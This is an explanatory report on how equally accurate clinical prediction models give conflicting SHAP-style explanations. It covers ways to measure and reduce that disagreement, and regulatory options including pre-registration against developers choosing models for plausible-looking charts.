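The 61% describes the development procedure, not the probability that lactate explains the patient's condition or that the deployed model's chart is correct. An exact SHAP chart describes the deployed model correctly even if every refit would produce a different chart.

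Refits can agree on an explanation that is wrong about the patient, because they may all have learned the same misleading pattern, as with asthma and pneumonia. Unmeasured variables can also make explanations misleading. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tested methods of estimating a variable's importance when relevant variables are missing. Intervals that accounted for the choice among good models, but not for error in estimating importance, never contained the true importance for all the models of interest.

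The explanation method can also produce agreement. Spieker and colleagues compared 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality. Two models had different top inputs in 12% of comparisons under SHAP, but in fewer than 1% under LIME. A study of the same models that used only LIME would therefore have found almost no disagreement. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether LIME was missing real differences or one input was in fact dominant.

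Refits may also miss important alternatives. Complete lists of good models, such as the one in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), exist only for simple kinds of model. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that for more complex kinds, researchers have to search for good models or sample them. A sample can be very narrow. The medical imaging networks that Lockfisch and colleagues compared differed only in the starting weights of one layer. If Thackshanaramana is right that models of the same family tend to agree, 200 refits of a boosted-tree model could give nearly identical explanations while an equally accurate logistic regression gave a different one.

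A fairly small set of models is sometimes enough. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), the 100 best trees often ranked the inputs much as the 10,000 best did. On one dataset about bank customers, the rank correlation with the 10,000 best was 0.64 for the best 100 trees, compared with −0.22 for the single best tree. But those 100 trees came from a systematic search, so the result is weak evidence about 100 random refits.

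A developer can also search for disagreement deliberately. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) describes methods for finding an extreme model within the tolerance. For the invented patient, the developer could look for the acceptable model that gives creatinine the largest share. This would show how much the explanation can change, whereas refits show how often it changes in practice.

### Changing an input and checking the response

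A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as expected. It requires only the finished model and some patient records, without outcomes. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 such tests for intensive care, based mainly on clinical guidelines. One is that raising a patient's lactate above 4 mmol/L should not lower the predicted risk of death. In symbols, if x is the original record and x′ the changed one, the model f should satisfy

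$$f(x') \ge f(x) - \epsilon$$

where ε is a small allowance, here one percentage point.

The pilot study tested three heart disease models, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90, on 61 patients. Increasing ST depression, an ECG sign that the heart may be short of blood, lowered the predicted risk for 77% to 87% of patients instead of raising it.

Reversed labels may explain much of this result. Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, but in the original dataset about 54% did not have it. If the labels were reversed in both the training and the test data, real risk factors would appear protective, but the AUC would not change. The metamorphic tests would then have detected a serious error that ordinary validation missed.

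The tests' validity depends on the medical knowledge behind them. One pilot test requires that changing a patient's sex should barely affect the prediction, but sex does predict heart disease, so a model that fails this test is not necessarily flawed. Wu and colleagues planned to have two or three intensive care physicians review each proposed test but had not yet done so.

A validation study could test that higher creatinine or urea never lowers the predicted risk. Models A and B would both pass, but the model with log-odds of −2 + 1.4c − 0.2u would fail because its predicted risk falls as urea rises. Such tests can detect a reversed sign, but not a difference in how models divide weight between two inputs that both raise the risk.

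Spieker and colleagues designed metamorphic tests for explanations. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices and one of wine quality, and kept the models within the 15% tolerance. They then shifted one input at a time for 50 test cases. The table gives the results for SHAP.

| Expected result | Violations, house prices | Violations, wine quality |
|---|---|---|
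| Changing the top-ranked input moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 26% |
| If two models have the same top input, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 14% |
| If two models have different top inputs, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 66% |
| Changing an input with almost no share has little effect | 33% | 28% |
| The top two inputs move the prediction in proportion to their shares | 51% | 70% |

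Spieker and colleagues infer from the third row that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method rather than the models. That is possible, but exact explanations can also fail their test, because it shifts every input by the same amount, while a SHAP share also depends on how far the patient's value is from the average. Suppose one input has a coefficient of 0.5 per standard deviation and is three standard deviations above average, and another has a coefficient of 1.0 and is one standard deviation above. The first gets the larger share, 1.5 against 1.0, although the model is twice as sensitive to the second.

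A fairer test for a clinical model would reset each input to its population average. In a linear model, this changes the log-odds by exactly the input's share. For the invented patient, the developer could run this test on the 60 refits that rank creatinine first. If resetting lactate lowered the predicted risk more than resetting creatinine, the cause might be explainer noise or an interaction between inputs. The developer should find out which before counting the split as real.

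### Patients whose correlated inputs diverge

Outcomes are needed to show that a model's predicted risk is wrong, because a metamorphic test can show only that the model's response is implausible. If refits differ in which of two correlated inputs they rely on, the most informative outcomes are those of patients in whom only one of the inputs is high.

For patients with high creatinine and average urea (c = 2, u = 0), model A predicts a risk of 50% and model B predicts 17%. Suppose 31% of such patients have the outcome. A study would need about 50 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting that A's prediction is too high, and about 60 to have the same chance of detecting that B's is too low. These are small numbers for a validation study, but an ordinary sample may contain hardly any such patients.

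Investigators could pool records from several hospitals, or look for patients with a condition that makes the two measurements diverge, such as a muscle injury that raises creatinine. They should choose patients by their inputs before looking at the outcomes. Results from patients with a muscle injury may not apply to everyone with the same values, because the injury affects the outcome in other ways.

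If there are too few suitable real patients, investigators can construct cases. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, did this with guidance from doctors. They note that a typical test set is 10% to 15% of the data and contains few patients in critical condition. The models they tested for predicting death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the serious conditions in the constructed cases. Constructed patients have no outcomes, so this method relies on doctors' judgement of what the risk should be and cannot check calibration.

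### Computing cost and access to data

Refitting a logistic regression hundreds of times takes little computation, but refitting a large neural network is harder. Lockfisch and colleagues started from networks that others had already trained on ordinary photographs. Their refits did not repeat that earlier training, which would have taken far more computation.

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes a method for neural networks that needs less computation. The method randomly switches off parts of a trained network and keeps the versions that still perform well enough. These versions all derive from one network, so they may vary less than networks trained from scratch.

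Explaining the refits can also take a long time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 people's predictions once. At that rate, 200 refits would take 200 days. Explaining the predictions for only 300 patients would take about a week across all 200 refits, if the time is proportional to the number of patients. Those 300 could include a random sample to estimate how common disagreement is, and some patients chosen because their correlated inputs diverge. The study should report the two groups separately. Exact methods for linear and tree-based models are much faster.

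Access to the data and code is probably a bigger obstacle than computing. Patient records are confidential, and developers may regard their code as a trade secret. An independent investigator could choose the tolerance and the test patients, then ask the developer to run the refits and return only the predictions and explanations. The investigator would have to trust that the developer had repeated the whole procedure. Some procedures are also hard to repeat, for example if a group of clinicians discussed the results and chose the predictors.

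### Why there is no agreed pass mark

Researchers have used several cut-offs, but none is based on evidence about harm to patients. Thackshanaramana counted two explanations as substantially different if their rank correlation was below 0.5, and found that 35.4% of comparisons met this definition, a rate that depends on the cut-off. Hwang and colleagues state that disagreement above their random reference does not establish practical harm.

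Bensmail sorts results into four categories instead of setting a pass mark. The explanations may form one consistent group, form several groups that depend on an identifiable choice, be scattered, or be too unclear to classify. When they are too unclear to classify, Bensmail recommends not claiming that the model has a single explanation. The categories also depend on cut-offs, but they give a developer more guidance on what to do next than a single score would.

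How much disagreement is acceptable can depend on how a hospital uses the explanations. A 47% chance of agreement may be acceptable if the chart only prompts a general review, but not if doctors choose a treatment from it. Riley and colleagues similarly leave it to the clinical context whether a prediction is too uncertain when 60% of a patient's plausible risks fall on one side of a treatment threshold and 40% on the other.

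A fixed pass mark would also be easy to game. If the test varied only the random seed, a developer could pass by using a fitting procedure that makes no random choices, even if fitting the model to a new sample of patients would change the explanation completely. A developer could also pass by choosing an explanation method that ranks the same input first for every model.

To set a pass mark based on harm, researchers would need to know how often clinicians act on the leading factor in an explanation and what happens to patients when they act on the wrong one. Nobody appears to have measured either for a deployed model.

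## Can explanation disagreement be reduced?

Developers can reduce explanation disagreement, but no method removes it completely. Averaging many models makes the sizes of their attributions more stable. Some training methods push models towards similar explanations, which sometimes makes the models less accurate. Other methods report only what the models have in common, without reducing the disagreement. A model simple enough to read directly needs no separate explanation method, but the reasons for its predictions may differ from those of another simple model that is equally accurate.

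Making the models' predictions agree does not guarantee that their explanations will agree. To explain a prediction for the patient with high creatinine and high urea, SHAP also calculates the predicted risk for high creatinine combined with other people's urea levels, most of which are much lower. Few real patients have such a combination, so models A and B can agree about nearly everyone in a hospital and still differ on the combinations that determine the explanation.

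*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* presents methods for making models' predictions agree. The main method finds a group of cases on which two models disagree strongly, then moves the predictions of the model that is less accurate for that group towards the real outcomes and the average prediction. On four non-medical datasets, this removed between 91% and nearly 100% of the disagreements larger than five percentage points, with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers did not measure explanations. Each correction adds the same amount to every prediction in a group, so within that group the model responds to small changes in its inputs as it did before.

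### Ensembles that can abstain

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Lockfisch and colleagues grouped their medical imaging networks into ensembles of two, five or ten. An ensemble gave a diagnosis only if all its members agreed, and otherwise left the image to a clinician. The table shows how often two networks of one type gave the same diagnosis, and how often two ensembles of ten such networks did.

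| Images | Two single networks | Two ensembles of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Chest x-rays | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Retinal scans | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 90.0% | 87.9% |

The fall for breast ultrasound probably does not mean that the ensembles contradicted each other more. The percentages cover images that the first ensemble diagnosed, and they appear to count an abstention by the second as a failure to agree.

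Abstention creates work for clinicians. With another type of network, two networks agreed on about 89% of the ultrasound images, so an ensemble of two would leave the other 11% undiagnosed. An ensemble of ten would abstain more often, but on no more than half the images, because all 50 networks of that type agreed on the other half. The diagnoses that the ensembles gave were generally more accurate. But abstention can't catch errors that all members share, and many of these errors remained on chest x-rays.

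Requiring unanimity is stricter than necessary. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let the members vote, and the ensemble abstains unless a statistical test shows that the leading class is clearly ahead of the second. With two classes and a 5% significance level, at least nine of ten members have to agree. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote is not significant.

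Ensembles of 20 networks with different random seeds abstained on 3.1% of patients when recommending a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, 1.4% of brain recordings when detecting seizures, and 1.9% of images when classifying colorectal tissue. When two ensembles both made a prediction, they never disagreed. The abstention rate was 16.5% on a small credit dataset, where single networks were much less consistent.

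The statistical guarantee covers only the predicted class. Many explanations of neural networks are based on gradients, and Black and colleagues prove that two networks can assign every case to the same class yet have almost unrelated gradients. In their seizure data, two networks' explanations of the same recording shared 12% of their five most important inputs, compared with 14% for one network's explanations of different recordings. A reader who knew which recording was being explained could therefore infer almost nothing about which inputs a second network would rank highest.

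### What averaging does to an explanation

Black and colleagues report that averaging networks roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on their main measures, and that agreement kept rising as they added networks. They used gradients, but there is reason to expect a similar effect with SHAP, because the SHAP values of an averaged model are the average of its members' SHAP values (*Partial Order in Chaos*).

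Suppose refits of the kidney model are equally likely to resemble A or B. For the patient with c = u = 2, creatinine's share is then 2.0 or 0.4, with an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If an ensemble averages the log-odds of n independent refits, the standard deviation of creatinine's share falls to

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

or about 0.25 for 10 refits and 0.08 for 100. Two large ensembles would both give creatinine and urea about 1.2 each.

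The ranking would still be arbitrary. The two shares add up to 2.4, so creatinine ranks first if the ensemble happens to contain more models like A, and urea ranks first if it contains more like B. A doctor who sees two bars of nearly equal length will probably consider both tests, but if software displays only "the main reason", that reason could still change when someone rebuilds the ensemble.

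*Partial Order in Chaos* compares explanations of five neural networks on artificial data in which two inputs matter equally. For a case where both inputs had the same value, the explanations of four networks ranked the second input higher. So did the explanation of the networks' average, with a share of 4.65 against 3.90. The network whose explanation ranked the first input higher was the second most accurate of the five. The average predicted better than any single network, but its explanation still wrongly ranked one input above the other.

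Averaging also removes only the variation among the models averaged. Bootstrap refits are all fitted to data from one group of patients and share its peculiarities, so a new group could shift the average.

### The objection that the average describes no model

An averaged explanation may not match any of the models behind it, as Bensmail found with the mixed gene lists. Equal shares of 1.2 are wrong for both A and B. Averages can also hide conflict between models. If urea raises the log-odds by 1 in half the models and lowers them by 1 in the other half, its average share is zero, although every model relies on it.

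The average explanation accurately describes the model that produces the patient's risk if the hospital uses the ensemble. If the hospital uses model A but displays the average of A and B, the chart is wrong. A doctor reading it would expect a fall of one standard deviation in urea to lower the log-odds by 0.6, but under model A it lowers them by only 0.2.

Averaging explanations can mislead researchers who want to learn about biology, because they may read the averaged list as one pattern when the models found two. Reporting how the individual explanations cluster would avoid this mistake.

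### Training one model to be stable

An ensemble of 200 networks needs 200 calculations for each patient. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* proposes a way to get some of the same stability from a single network. The developer first fits 200 networks to bootstrap samples. The final network is then trained to fit the original data while staying close to the bootstrap networks' predictions. It minimises

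$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|\log f_m(x_i) - \log f_\theta(x_i)\bigr|$$

where L is the usual error, f_θ is the final network, f_m is one of M bootstrap networks, and the x_i are the N training patients. A larger λ puts more weight on stability.

The researchers measured how far each network's predictions were from the median of the bootstrap predictions. With the penalty, the average difference fell from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points of risk in the GUSTO-I heart attack data, from 8.8 to 5.7 in the Framingham data, and from 9.2 to 7.1 in SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients. The AUCs hardly changed.

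These results are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. The penalty pulls the network towards the bootstrap predictions, so training optimizes almost directly for closeness to their median. A more direct test would repeat the whole procedure on different samples and compare the final networks.

The ordinary GUSTO-I network also looks unusual. Its prediction differed significantly from the bootstrap median for 87% of patients, whereas sampling variation alone should produce about 5%. Some other difference in training may explain the gap, which would exaggerate the benefit of the penalty.

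The paper doesn't show that the explanations became more stable either. It compares the SHAP values of the penalised network with those of the ordinary one. The rank correlations are 0.894 for GUSTO-I and 0.965 for Framingham in the paper's summary, but 0.862 and 0.923 in its results. The correlation for SUPPORT is 0.529. A high correlation means that the penalty changed the explanation little, so if the ordinary network's explanation depended on chance, the penalised network's may too.

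The penalty can also fail to favour either A or B. If half the bootstrap models resemble A and half resemble B, moving a prediction towards one group moves it the same distance away from the other, so A, B and every model whose predictions lie between theirs receive the same penalty. The penalty has more effect when most of the bootstrap models cluster around one solution.

### Training models to share an explanation

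The team that found inconsistent explanations of chest x-rays has also tried to train networks to give consistent ones. In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) trained ten networks together, with different random seeds or orders of the training data. An additional network learned to identify which of the ten had produced a given SHAP explanation. The researchers trained the ten both to predict the outcome and to prevent the additional network from identifying the source of an explanation. The final model averaged the ten networks' predictions.

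The table compares these ensembles with single networks, using the researchers' earlier consistency score. A score of 1 means a classifier cannot tell two models' explanations apart. The last two columns give the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Consistency, single network | Consistency, trained ensemble | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8% | 87.4% |
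| Raised blood sugar | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1% | 72.3% |

The researchers consider the loss of accuracy worth the gain in consistency. But on the blood sugar task, that loss means about 11 more wrong predictions for every 100 patients, so the old and new models are no longer equally accurate. A network can also make its explanations perfectly consistent by giving every patient the same prediction, and Watson and colleagues warn that this makes training unstable.

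When models predicted death from MIMIC-IV hospital records, accuracy changed little and consistency rose only from 0.02 to 0.10. At 0.10, a classifier could still identify the right model about 95% of the time.

A second measure, based on the overall distribution of SHAP values, improved much less, by 11% for breast cancer and 5% for blood sugar.

For breast cancer, one of the ten networks picked at random scored 0.14, hardly better than an ordinary network. Averaging therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, which a hospital would lose if it kept just one network to save computing time.

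### Reporting a range

Instead of changing the models, a developer can report how much they differ. Fisher and colleagues, who gave the formal definition of the Rashomon set, proposed a measure called model class reliance. It starts with how much a single model f relies on an input, measured by shuffling that input's values among patients:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{error of } f \text{ after shuffling}}{\text{original error of } f}$$

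A value of 1 means shuffling makes no difference. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the Rashomon set. If the lowest value for creatinine is well above 1, every good model of that kind relies on it. If the range runs from 1 to 3, some good models do not rely on creatinine and others rely on it heavily.

Donnelly and colleagues' Rashomon importance distribution, published in 2023, shows how common the extremes of the range are, which the range alone does not. They draw many bootstrap samples, find the Rashomon set for each, and record an input's importance in every model. The resulting distribution covers both the choice of model and the sample of patients. The main practical limit is that the method needs a list of the good models for every sample, which is feasible only for simple kinds of model.

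Both methods describe importance across a population, so neither tells a clinician how far the explanation of one patient's risk could change.

### Keeping only what every good model supports

*Partial Order in Chaos* addresses individual predictions. For each case, it keeps an input only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees on whether that input raises or lowers the prediction. It then ranks one input above another only if every model agrees that the first matters more. This leaves some pairs of inputs unranked, so the result is a partial order.

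Suppose A and B also use age, which adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the patient with c = u = 2. The table also includes two new models, F and G, each with a coefficient of 1.4 for one kidney test and −0.2 for the other.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Urea | 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 2.8 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If only models A and B fall within the tolerance, the consensus is useful. In both models, all three inputs raise this patient's predicted risk, and each kidney test matters more than age. The models rank the two kidney tests differently, so the explanation doesn't place either test above the other.

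If a wider tolerance also admits F and G, the models no longer agree on the sign of either kidney test, so both tests drop out of the explanation. The only thing all four models still agree on is that age raises the risk. But age accounts for just 0.3 of the total of 2.7, and a doctor would learn nothing about the patient's kidneys.

Reporting ranges has a similar problem. Creatinine's and urea's shares add up to 2.4 in every model, so no model gives both tests a low share. But each share ranges from −0.4 to 2.8 across the models, and reporting the two ranges separately might suggest that neither test matters much. An explanation that treats the two kidney tests as one input could show that together they raise the risk by much more than age does.

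A single model that contradicts a statement is enough to remove it, even if the statement holds for 999 others. *Partial Order in Chaos* argues that this rule is justified because the contradicting model is also a good one. Majority voting can also produce contradictions. If three models rank the inputs creatinine–urea–age, urea–age–creatinine and age–creatinine–urea, then two of the three put creatinine above urea, two put urea above age, and two put age above creatinine.

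In practice, some useful statements still hold across models. The researchers studied models that imitate the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and compared a young Black defendant who had a high score with an older white defendant who had a low one. In the best model, race contributed to the gap between their scores. Among models whose training loss was within 2% of the best, some gave race the opposite sign, but age was the most important reason for the gap in all of them.

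The method currently works only for certain kinds of model, and a consensus can cover fewer models than it appears to. In the random forest test, the researchers trained 1,000 trees to predict income and considered every forest that used at least 798 of them. Any two of those forests share at least 596 trees, so agreement between them is much easier to reach than agreement among all good models.

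### Models that clinicians can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, developers should use inherently interpretable models, such as points scores and short decision trees, instead of the usual approach of building a complex model and explaining it afterwards. She argues, as Babic and colleagues later did, that an explanation produced afterwards cannot be completely faithful to the model. She also argues that a carefully built simple model is often as accurate as a complex one when the inputs are meaningful measurements, as in most health records.

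Rashomon sets strengthen this argument. Having very many models that are about equally accurate causes explanation disagreement, but it also means there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple enough to read.

A readable model avoids explainer noise and disagreement between explanation methods. A clinician can see how a points score reaches its total, so the hospital does not need LIME or a sampling version of SHAP. The choice of model still matters, because A and B are both simple enough to work out by hand but give different reasons for the same patient's prediction. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* notes that many decision trees with very different structures can fit a dataset well. It suggests condensing the reconciled predictions of many models into one interpretable model, but does not test that step.

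Using fewer inputs does not eliminate the disagreement either. A developer could drop urea because it is closely correlated with creatinine, and creatinine would then appear in the explanation of every refit. But another developer could drop creatinine instead, and the two models might be equally accurate.

Simple models let people compare the alternatives and choose for a reason. Clinicians could reject F and G because a higher urea level should not lower the predicted risk. They could prefer a model that gives the two tests equal weight, or one that uses the cheaper test. Others might still dispute their choice, but it would not depend on a random seed.

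Explanation methods can help build such models. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used records of 220,341 people in Scotland aged 50 or over to predict falls and related injuries within a year. They trained a random forest and used its SHAP values to recommend changes to a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. The changes removed 15 of the 59 possible inputs, allowed curved effects for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation, and let the effects of some inputs, including frailty, vary with age.

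The guided model had a C-index (the equivalent of the AUC for this kind of data) of 0.719, compared with 0.715 for the original Cox model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.001 to 0.007. When the researchers started with 409 inputs, the C-index rose more, from 0.713 to 0.722, while the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129. Yan and Tsaftaris tested the models on held-out patients from the same region, so performance elsewhere could differ.

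This use of SHAP is safer than showing a chart at the bedside, because developers can test each recommendation before it affects any patient. But refitting the forest might have produced different recommendations. The two Cox models also show how readable models can conflict. Their difference of 0.004 is statistically significant but well within the tolerance of 0.02 that Adu Bonsu used, so whether they count as equally accurate depends on the definition. The guided model omits eight classes of medication that were among the original candidates, so a patient's prescription could contribute to a high predicted risk in one model and have no effect in the other.

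## Should approval or hospital adoption depend on it?

Approval should probably depend on explanation disagreement for some devices but not for most. The case for testing for disagreement is strong if the explanation helps decide a patient's treatment or if staff are supposed to use it to catch the model's mistakes, but weak if staff would do the same thing whatever the explanation showed. Hospitals can apply the same distinction when they buy or update a model, and they can ask vendors for information that regulators do not require.

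### Five policies for two tools

How much explanation disagreement should matter for approval or adoption depends on how the explanation is used, as two hypothetical tools show. The first alerts nurses to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse examines every patient whose predicted risk passes a threshold, whatever factors the chart beside the alert lists. The second estimates the risk that a heart failure patient will decompensate and recommends treating whichever treatable factor contributes most to that risk. It recommends a diuretic if that factor is NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, and a blood transfusion if it is low haemoglobin. Two equally accurate versions of the second tool could recommend different treatments for the same patient because they disagree about which factor contributes most.

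| Policy | Sepsis alert | Heart failure tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore disagreement | No check | No check |
| Disclose it | Report how often refits name a different leading factor | Also report how often refits recommend a different treatment |
| Test it where the explanation matters | No test, unless staff use the chart to dismiss alarms | Test before approval |
| Require an interpretable model for some uses | Probably exempt | Points score or short decision tree |
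| Set a limit for every device | Must stay within the limit | Must stay within the limit |

### Ignoring or disclosing disagreement

Most critics of explanation requirements have not written about disagreement between equally accurate models, but their arguments suggest that regulators should ignore it. Ghassemi's group and Babic's group would put more weight on validation and trials. In *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare*, Dekker (2022) argues that requiring explainability is more likely to harm patient safety than to improve it, and would replace the requirement with specific objectives. For a diagnostic model, clinicians mostly need to know how accurate it is, whose data the developers used and whether accuracy varies between groups.

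Ignoring disagreement avoids delaying useful tools. It suits the sepsis alert but is a poor policy for the heart failure tool. Suppose a trial shows that patients do better when doctors follow the tool's recommendations, and the manufacturer then retrains the model and checks only its AUC and calibration. The new version may recommend transfusions for patients who would have been given diuretics under the old one, so the trial doesn't show that following the new version helps.

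*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* makes the most detailed case for disclosure, but it covers disagreement in predictions rather than explanations. It measures this disagreement for each person with a conflict ratio, which runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A hospital could store a few alternative models and have a clinician review the cases with high ratios.

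Measuring disagreement may not require many models. In one test on reoffending data, 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, while the complete set of more than two million trees did so for 52%. A hospital could use the models stored for such a check to see how often the leading factor changes from one model to another.

Disclosure could stop doctors from assuming that a chart shows the only reasonable account of a patient's risk. But it requires refitting the model and takes up clinicians' attention. A nurse answering a sepsis alarm gains nothing from learning that 39% of refits rank another factor first. For the heart failure tool, a doctor who learns that 60% of refits recommend a diuretic and 40% a transfusion knows to be careful, but still does not know which treatment is right, because the majority could easily be wrong.

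### Testing it where the explanation matters

A regulator could instead ask what the explanation is for. If the manufacturer says the explanation identifies what to treat, it is a claimed function of the device. If the manufacturer relies on staff to read the explanation to spot wrong predictions, it is a safety control. In either case, the regulator would ask the manufacturer to compare explanations across refits of the model.

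No one appears to have published a proposal for exactly this policy, but it fits Dekker's preference for specific objectives. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a US think tank, gives a related reason for targeting. It warns against compliance costs for devices that can give different outputs for the same input, where the variation neither endangers patients nor reduces clinical value.

The heart failure tool would clearly need the test. The sepsis alert would not, as long as nurses examine every patient it flags. But it would need the test if the manufacturer argues that frequent false alarms are acceptable because nurses can read the chart and dismiss them, since the chart would then be a safety control.

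*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that oversight should not assume perfect clinicians and that developers should test AI with minimal clinical supervision. Such a test is a useful way to check this claim. A sepsis alert that is safe enough under those conditions does not need the chart as a safeguard. If the alert is safe only when nurses use the chart to catch errors, the manufacturer is relying on an effect that Jabbour and colleagues could not clearly find in their experiment.

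The weakness of this policy is that a manufacturer could label the chart "for information only" and leave it on the screen, where doctors would still use it to choose treatments. Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) reports that some developers already avoid explicit medical claims so that their tools fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* describes developers removing useful features, such as time-sensitive alerts, for the same reason. Reason Foundation uses this to argue for lighter regulation, but it is also a reason for regulators to look at how doctors use a chart as well as how the manual describes it.

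### Interpretable models and universal limits

Rudin supports inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in general, and Babic and colleagues support them for allocating scarce resources. If the heart failure tool were a points score, doctors could see that it recommends a transfusion whenever low haemoglobin adds the most points, and they could object to that rule before it harmed anyone.

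Besides any loss of accuracy, this policy would make it harder for developers to protect their models commercially, because a points score that doctors can read is difficult to keep secret. Dekker, writing mainly about Canadian law, explains that developers often prefer trade secrecy because copyright protects only the code and patents on algorithms are hard to obtain. The policy also does not distinguish between models A and B, which are both easy to read.

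Few people seem to support a limit on explanation disagreement for every device. Watson and colleagues come closest, since they accepted a large loss of accuracy in exchange for more consistent explanations, but they did not propose a condition of approval. A universal limit would have the advantage of covering uses that the manufacturer never declared.

However, the disagreement rate is a poor measure of danger. Suppose refits of the sepsis alert name different leading factors for 50% of patients, and staff choose a treatment from the chart for 1% of those patients. The choice of refit then affects treatment for 0.5% of patients. Refits of the heart failure tool disagree for only 10% of patients, but doctors follow 80% of its recommendations, so the choice affects treatment for 8%. A 30% limit on disagreement would block the alert but allow the heart failure tool, even though the choice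 of refit affects treatment more often with the heart failure tool.

A tool that consistently recommended the wrong treatment would also meet the limit. Testing every device would add to costs that, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, already lead some manufacturers to abandon promising tools. If the sepsis alert were abandoned, hospitals might detect some cases of sepsis later.

### Choosing a model for its explanations

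Any policy that rewards good-looking explanations gives developers a reason to choose models that produce them. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

One study used automated model-building software on 23 public datasets, with a standard random forest as the baseline for each. It looked for more accurate models in which the forest's most important input was no longer among the top three. An hour's search found none for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, that input fell out of the top three in almost every more accurate model. On a heart disease dataset, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

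This may be harder than the results suggest, because a random forest with default settings can be easy to beat and the small samples used for SHAP add noise. The results also mostly concern importance across a population. Inputs that share information with others were the most vulnerable, as creatinine and urea would be. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

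A developer who tries many models is much more likely to find one whose chart hides a particular fault. Suppose 5% of equally accurate refits produce such a chart. A developer who picks one refit at random has a 5% chance of submitting such a chart. A developer who searches for one has a 64% chance of finding at least one among 20 independent refits, and more than a 99% chance among 100.

A chart can describe its model correctly without revealing a fault. Suppose the sepsis alert relies on the fact that doctors order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis. In one version, an input records whether the test was ordered, so the chart shows the shortcut. Another version has no such input, but its developers insert a standard value when a patient has no lactate result, so the lactate value still indicates which patients were tested. Its chart lists lactate, which looks medically sensible.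 Both versions may largely repeat what doctors already suspect, but a rule that rewards plausible explanations would favour the second.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that when a model works in an implausible way, a faithful explanation of it will also look implausible, so scoring explanations by plausibility penalises the faithful one. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can deceive users, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

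Developers should still reject models that make no medical sense. Selection becomes a problem when a developer looks through many models and shows the regulator only the most convincing one. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that even an audit with full access to the code and data can miss this, unless the developer registered its search plan beforehand. They note that the FDA already requires registered statistical plans for drug trials.

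For a clinical prediction model, the plan could state which kinds of model and settings the developer will try, how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal, which explanation method the developer will use, and how they will choose the final model. The developer would also log every model they fitted, including the rejected ones, and any departure from the plan. If clinicians rejected a model as implausible, the developer would record why.

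Sharma and colleagues suggest another check, in which a reviewer fits a range of reasonable models and sees where the submitted explanation falls among those models' explanations. An unusual explanation would justify questions but would not prove manipulation, since the developer may have had a good reason for an unusual choice. Testing directly for the suspected fault is more reliable. For the sepsis alert, investigators could measure how well it identifies sepsis before anyone has ordered a lactate test. Poor performance at that stage would reveal the fault in both versions, whatever their charts showed.

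### Structured safety arguments

A developer could add its record of how it chose the model to a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. In a safety case, the developer claims that a system is safe enough for a particular use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build such an argument for a machine-learning component, from its safety requirements and data to its testing and deployment. The BIG Argument (short for balanced, integrated and grounded) covers the whole AI system and includes ethical and social questions.

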